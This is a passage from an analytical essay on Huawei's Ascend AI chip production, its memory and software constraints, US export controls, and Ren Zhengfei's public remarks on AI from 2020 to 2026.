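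By this measure, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is equivalent to about half an H100, down from three-quarters for the older 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the 950. SMIC's process leaves more defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one, so Huawei cut the two dies in each chip from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. But the 950 can calculate directly with shorter numbers, which the 910C cannot, so it is faster on work that tolerates less precision.

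The 910C's memory, like its TSMC dies, came from abroad. Analysts who took one apart found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers, the silicon discs that foundries cut into dies, through a Chinese chip company called Sophgo, which has denied any business with Huawei. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect. In June 2025, Ren based his confidence on chips with foreign parts that Huawei could not easily replace once they ran out.

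Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and thinks memory now limits Huawei more than anything else. It breaks down the year's production like this:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
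| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR to cope with the shortage. A chip running a model first processes the user's request, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answer, which requires fetching data from memory repeatedly. The 950PR handles the first stage, where slow memory matters less, and Huawei saves its scarce fast memory for the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

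Some of these numbers are guesses. To estimate smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products came from illegal sales, and converted the money into memory at $15 a gigabyte. It also assumed that Huawei gets 80 per cent of the smuggled memory and 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026. Its total nonetheless matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's shipping plans. Because the gap is about 25 times, Epoch AI could have missed half of Huawei's production without changing the conclusion much.

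The choice of unit matters more, because H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed and ignore memory, networks and software. Huawei does better when the measure is how fast the chips can fetch data, which often determines how quickly a model answers. With only Chinese HBM, it would still reach just 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

### The software gap

Huawei's chips are probably further behind Nvidia's in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has refined since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came more than a decade later, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek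 went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

Ren was right that Washington cannot stop Chinese programmers from writing code, but Huawei's main difficulty is getting demanding customers to use its software and find its faults. CUDA is strong because such customers have used it for years. Export controls may give Huawei similar customers by pushing Chinese AI companies onto Ascend.

Huawei's own case rests partly on this. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new graduates in 2026 that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) translates a summary of the talk from the Xinsheng Community. Guo argued that rapid changes in AI may weaken advantages such as CUDA, and that Huawei should help customers run any model well on its hardware. He could be right about CUDA, especially if AI tools make it easy to rewrite programs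 for another company's chips. That would let Huawei get more out of the chips it has, but its chip output would still depend on memory and on SMIC. Ren has played down the shortage itself, predicting a surplus of compute, as Caixin Global (2025) reported.

### The Tau Scaling Law and LogicFolding

In May 2026 Huawei named its approach the Tau Scaling Law, and Ren endorsed it in July. Engineers use the Greek letter tau for a delay, and here it stands for the time a system spends moving data and calculating with it. Shrinking transistors is one way to cut that time. Huawei also hopes to cut it with shorter wires, faster links between chips and better software, all of which Nvidia is working on too. Calling it a law overstates it, because it is so far mostly a plan, whereas Moore's law described decades of results.

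LogicFolding is the most original part of the plan. Huawei splits a circuit across two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, so that signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of a long one across the chip. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit in each square millimetre of chip area. Huawei is starting with the Kirin processors in its phones. For the 2026 model it reports 54 per cent more transistors in the same area, 41 per cent less power and a 13 per cent higher top speed. Huawei measured the power saving with the chip running slower, so buyers cannot get that saving and the higher speed at the same time.

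Phones get folded chips first because phone chips are small. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre Kirin dies have no fatal defect. At the same rate of defects, 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. A folded chip needs two good dies, so if Huawei stacked them without testing them first, about half the phone chips and about 1 per cent of the AI chips would work. Large AI chips also give off far more heat, and a stack is harder to cool.

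The Ascend 990, due in 2030, will be the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack its own logic in 2028, on a 1.6-nanometre process that Huawei cannot use. Stacking is still a sensible approach for Huawei, because export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond layers of silicon together, and China has long experience in packaging chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei may eventually catch up, but probably not by 2030.

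### Thanking Trump

In October 2026 Ren told the *New York Times* that China would eventually overtake the US in chips. The newspaper published the interview on 26 November, two days after a jury convicted Huawei. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes Ren's message to the American president: "Pass on our thanks to him." Huawei executives call a gilded hallway at the Shenzhen headquarters the Trump Corridor. Ren said the sanctions had turned Huawei into "a company of our own country". In 2019 he had discouraged patriotic slogans and wanted to keep buying American chips.

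His forecast has no date, so Epoch AI's doubts about 2030 do not contradict it. But nobody could prove it wrong, either.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chair, has similarly thanked Washington, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*. Some American analysts agree that the controls backfired. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips makes it better at producing its own. Tech Policy Press adds that Chinese companies which used to prefer American chips now design products for Chinese ones.

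These critics are probably right that the sanctions gave Huawei a motive to help SMIC improve. Before 2019 it had little reason to, because it could order from TSMC. In 2020 TSMC was making Huawei's best phone processor on a 5-nanometre process, and six years later SMIC still offers Huawei nothing clearly denser. The sanctions may well have strengthened China's chip industry, but they have almost certainly made Huawei's own chips worse.

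The backfire argument is also stronger against the ban on Nvidia's chips, which sends customers to Huawei, than against the limits on equipment and memory. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, criticises sweeping controls for hastening China's rise but still supports keeping EUV machines out of China. Extra customers do little for Huawei's output now because, as Xu admits, the company cannot make enough chips for the Chinese market. They matter more in the long run, because their money pays for new factories and their complaints help Huawei improve CANN.

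Much of the public argument comes from people with a stake in it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. He wants permission to sell there, and a strong Huawei makes American restrictions look futile. Chris McGuire disputes Huang's remark in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, which gives him a motive to think the controls work. Schneider suspects that Beijing and Huawei understate their strength so that Washington will see easing the controls as a small concession.

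That would explain why Ren said in 2025 that the US had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. It does not explain his boast in 2026. But the boast could serve the same purpose, because an American official who believed that sanctions had helped Huawei would have a good reason to lift them.

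## What Ren says about AI, 2020 to 2026

Ren is less sure of himself on AI than on chips, and calls himself an amateur on the subject. He has spent much of the past six years responding to the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari.

### The debate with Harari

Ren and Harari shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2020, in a session moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*. In Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), Harari warned mainly about "hacking human beings". He said an organisation with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data about a person could know that person better than they know themselves, and then predict and manipulate their decisions. Harari thought the world was very close to this point, and he saw the danger in China's state surveillance and in American companies that track their customers.

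Minton Beddoes asked Ren whether Huawei already knew people that well. Ren said he wasn't sure Harari's vision would come true but wouldn't dismiss it. He then said that a company needs a deep understanding of mines to run one by remote control, which didn't address Harari's worry about data on people. Ren also avoided part of a question about whether Americans had reason to fear an authoritarian government leading in AI. He replied that China was a toddler in the field and that the US worried too much because it was used to being champion.

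Harari also warned of an arms race, in which governments may develop a technology they know is dangerous because they can't trust their rivals to hold back. He gave autonomous weapons as the clearest case, but thought the winner might not need weapons. He asked whether Brazil would still be independent, or would be a "data colony", if someone in Beijing or San Francisco held the medical and sexual history of every Brazilian politician, judge and journalist.

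Ren compared AI to the atom bomb, which terrified everyone when he was seven or eight. Atomic technology went on to generate electricity and treat cancer, and he thought AI could do less harm than the bomb had, so there was no need to panic. Harari drew the opposite lesson from the bomb. Everybody knew that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war, so even Cold War enemies agreed on rules, but many people believe they can win an AI race, which makes racing more tempting. Harari's argument was stronger, since power stations and radiotherapy did not make the bombs safer. On autonomous weapons, Ren said only that he was not a military expert, and that if everyone could make weapons they would be no more than sticks.

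Ren's optimism depended partly on what he meant by AI. He said Huawei studied only "weak AI", which works within a closed system with clear rules and complete information. He thought electronics would not enter people's minds in the next 20 or 30 years, if ever. He also thought people would not become gods, because they die at about 80 and their souls cannot carry on.

### ChatGPT and the 98 per cent

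Three years later Ren took back the argument about souls. On 24 February 2023, at the meeting where he announced Huawei had replaced 13,000 components, he said the future world would be "terrifying". *What Huawei's CEO Thinks of America* (Zhang, 2023) translates his remarks. Ren admitted that he had not answered Harari well at Davos, because he knew little about social questions. He now thought digital souls would not disappear and later generations could inherit them. He remembered Harari warning that people would become slaves to machines, although in Huawei's transcript of the Davos discussion only Ren mentions enslavement.

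ChatGPT was then three months old, and Ren was more interested in who would benefit from it. He said the companies that make AI platforms might directly account for less than 2 per cent of AI's contribution to society. The other 98 per cent would come from its use in industry and farming. Ma (2023) reported the same split in *Huawei replaces 13,000 components in 3 years under US ban*, published in the state newspaper *China Daily*. Asia Times summarised Ren's answer as 98 per cent of applications serving industry and 2 per cent serving consumers, which doesn't match its own translation.

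Ren gave no calculation for these figures, but they are plausible as a rough statement that users gain far more from a technology than its inventors do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created. But a small share of a very large total can still be a lot of money, and the factories can't get their 98 per cent until somebody has built the models.

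The split also suited Huawei, which sells equipment to mines, ports and steelworks. Ren said the company would build only the computing platform underneath AI and leave the applications to others. ChatGPT would increase demand for computing and network traffic, and Huawei sells equipment for both. Huawei did not keep strictly to that plan. By November 2025, Ren was listing Celia, Huawei's chat assistant for phones and cars, among the company's projects.

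His best evidence in 2023 was that coal mines in Shanxi province had cut their workforce by 60 to 70 per cent. Asia Times translates this as a cut in underground workers at a single mine. A cut in underground workers makes more sense than a cut in total staff, because Ren added that most people now wore suits and worked in control rooms on the surface.

### Meetings with student programmers

Huawei sponsors the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and Ren has met its coaches and winners several times. In August 2023 he told them that a fourth industrial revolution was beginning, built on a "huge abundance of computing power". According to the minutes in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Students Engaged in ICPC Challenge Championship Powered by Huawei* (2023), he promised that new technology would help eliminate poverty. He said the students would shine during an AI revolution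 lasting two or three decades.

He was more ambivalent in October 2024, at the meeting where he said Huawei could not yet claim to have survived. In Geopolitechs' translation, he called the trend towards AI unstoppable and compared it to the British invention of trains, steamships and textile machinery. He said textile workers had wanted to smash the machines, but that this didn't stop progress and Britain still makes fine cloth.

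Ren also returned to Harari, who he said expected AI to develop a soul. Ren asked what would happen to humanity if AI could recreate itself, and said he didn't know, but he believed this would not happen in the next 30 years. He said the world would still need people to create things, but fewer of them.

### "The last technological revolution"

In his June 2025 interview with the *People's Daily*, Ren said that AI "may be the last technological revolution in human society", though he allowed that nuclear fusion might be another. In the English version, Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025), he adds that AI will develop over decades and centuries. Schneider notes that the remark made headlines outside the Party press.

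It sounds like a much stronger claim that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make. Ren's exception for fusion doesn't fit that idea, because Good's machine could work out fusion for itself. A timescale of centuries doesn't fit it either. Ren said nothing in the interview about machines taking over research, although Fakti's *Artificial intelligence could become the last technological revolution of humanity* (2025) reported that he had.

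Ren did not explain why AI would be the last revolution. He may have meant that AI is so general that most later advances will be applications of it. Taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with his prediction five months later that quantum computers would certainly succeed.

He also said that China was well placed, citing its electricity supply, its telecommunications network and its hundreds of millions of young people. Electricity is the most convincing of these, since Huawei's AI systems use about twice as much per calculation as Nvidia's. The network matters because a state programme called "east data, west computing" puts data centres in western provinces, where power is cheaper, to serve eastern cities. The young people are a weaker argument, because China's population has been shrinking since 2022 and yearly births roughly halved between 2016 and 2023. If AI really takes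 decades or centuries to develop, China will have far fewer young people for most of that time.

### AGI and coal mines

On 14 November 2025 Ren met the ICPC's coaches and winners again. A coach from Beijing asked him how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Ren gave no date. According to Huawei's minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), he said that the US was exploring AGI and superintelligence to settle what it means to be human and where society is going, while China was studying how to use AI in practice. His wording in the Chinese minutes is blunter, and he says there that China is working out "how to do things".

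Ren gave many examples of AI in use. In a blast furnace, a model calculates the right temperature for each layer and predicts the iron's silicon content two hours ahead, so operators can adjust the mix of ore and fuel. He said this made furnaces 1 per cent more efficient. In coal mines 500 to 700 metres down, software combines data from the tunnels into continuous live video, and operators on the surface drive the machinery. Herders in Tibet can have their livers scanned for parasites with a small ultrasound probe, which sends the data 3,000 kilometres to a diagnostic centre in Shenzhen.

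Another model makes coal sorting 0.1 per cent more precise. Ren asked his audience to multiply that by 4 billion tonnes, which gives 4 million tonnes, worth perhaps $400 million a year at $100 a tonne. Huawei spends about 60 times as much on research and development. China would need a great many gains of this size to justify Ren's figure of 98 per cent, which he repeated at the same meeting without the "may be" he had used in 2023. Machines that replace most of a mine's underground workers are probably worth far more than the improvement in sorting.

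Ren's contrast is wrong about Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and by September he was calling superintelligence the ultimate aim. Even at Huawei, marketing strategist Li Changwei wrote in January 2024 about how China's AI industry should compete "as AGI draws near". The contrast fits government policy better, since Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy.

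Ren also spoke as if a country had to choose between building AGI and applying AI in industry. But if an American company built a system that could do most intellectual work, that system could presumably help run a blast furnace too, and the company might quickly catch up in the uses where China leads. If AGI is decades away, China's experience in mines and factories will be worth much more. Ren's case for concentrating on applications therefore depends on AI developing as slowly as he expects.

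### Jobs

On unemployment, Ren had said at Davos that AI would create more wealth and that distributing it was a matter for policy and law. In October 2024 he said that companies didn't need to worry about unemployment. He said people who lost their jobs would work less and earn less, and a richer society could support them.

By November 2025 he was suggesting that the state could give laid-off workers training vouchers and turn empty schools and factories into vocational colleges. He argued that if a factory makes 100 units with workers and 120 without them, the country is richer and can retrain the workers the factory no longer needs. He said AI had already taken over about 30 per cent of software engineers' workload and might reach 60 or 70 per cent. He also wanted China to automate slowly, to keep society stable, although Huawei sells equipment for unmanned mines.

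His factory example leaves out who gets the 120 units. They belong to the factory's owner, who no longer pays wages, so the workers gain only if the state takes some of the money and spends it on them. Retraining also requires jobs that AI can't do. The coach had asked what young people should study if AGI replaced many professions, and Ren's answer assumed that most of those professions would still exist.

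### A surplus of compute

At the same meeting, a doctoral student from Princeton asked how Huawei would cope with restrictions on key components, given that academic researchers were short of compute. Ren replied that there would be a surplus. The English minutes put this "in the near future", while the Chinese minutes have only *yihou* ("later" or "in future").

He reasoned that engineers can predict supply, because Huawei has already announced its next chips, the Ascend 950, 960 and 970. He argued that nobody can predict demand, which might not grow in a straight line, and concluded that a surplus was inevitable. This doesn't follow, because demand that doesn't grow in a straight line could just as easily outrun supply.

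So far the evidence is mostly against him. Eric Xu admitted that Huawei could not make enough chips for mainland China in September 2026, and Chinese companies were also renting Nvidia chips abroad. But some evidence supports Ren. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that many of China's new AI data centres were idle, often because developers had built them in the wrong places or with unsuitable hardware. China can have too many data centres like these and still not have enough good chips.

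Xu was describing Huawei's present supply and Ren the eventual balance, so both could be right, but customers would have more reason to order early if they believed Xu. Guo Ping's view is further from Ren's than Xu's is, since it would be odd for a company that expects a glut to want to become Nvidia. Guo and Ren are closer on models, because Guo's wish to support any model a customer chooses fits Ren's 2023 plan to supply only the platform.

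It is strange for the head of a chipmaker to forecast a glut of what his company sells. He may believe it, since he also spoke of abundant computing power in 2023. But the forecast also makes Huawei's chip shortage seem less important. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reports the forecast alongside his argument that AI's value lies in practical uses such as mining and healthcare.

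### Risk and rules

Ren has said very little about the dangers that worry many AI researchers, such as systems that escape human control. The subject does not come up in the minutes of August 2023 or in the *People's Daily* interview. His clearest statement on regulation dates from Davos, where he agreed with Harari that rules should determine what scientists may research. He didn't say who should write them or what they should forbid. He mentioned that a line he had written for a recent article in *The Economist* asked what would happen if semiconductors merged with genetics. The editors cut it, and he agreed at once because the issue was so complicated.

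When someone raised privacy in February 2023, Ren replied that Huawei provided only the "black soil" in which customers grow their own applications, and that the data belonged to them. This does not answer Harari's question about surveillance, because some of those customers are governments. In November 2025, Ren listed security in cities first among the things China wanted from AI. The cameras and software used for city security can also be used to monitor citizens, but he did not discuss how to limit their use.

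At that meeting he explained why he avoids such questions. He said Huawei looks three to five years ahead and leaves the next 10 to 20 years to visionaries and scientists, and the period from 2045 to 3045 to sociologists and anthropologists such as Harari. When a student asked about quantum computers breaking the world's encryption, Ren said he would deal with that when it happened. He said AI was moving too fast for him to know what would happen in five to ten years, let alone in 20. A year earlier, however, he had said that AI would not recreate itself for another 30 years.
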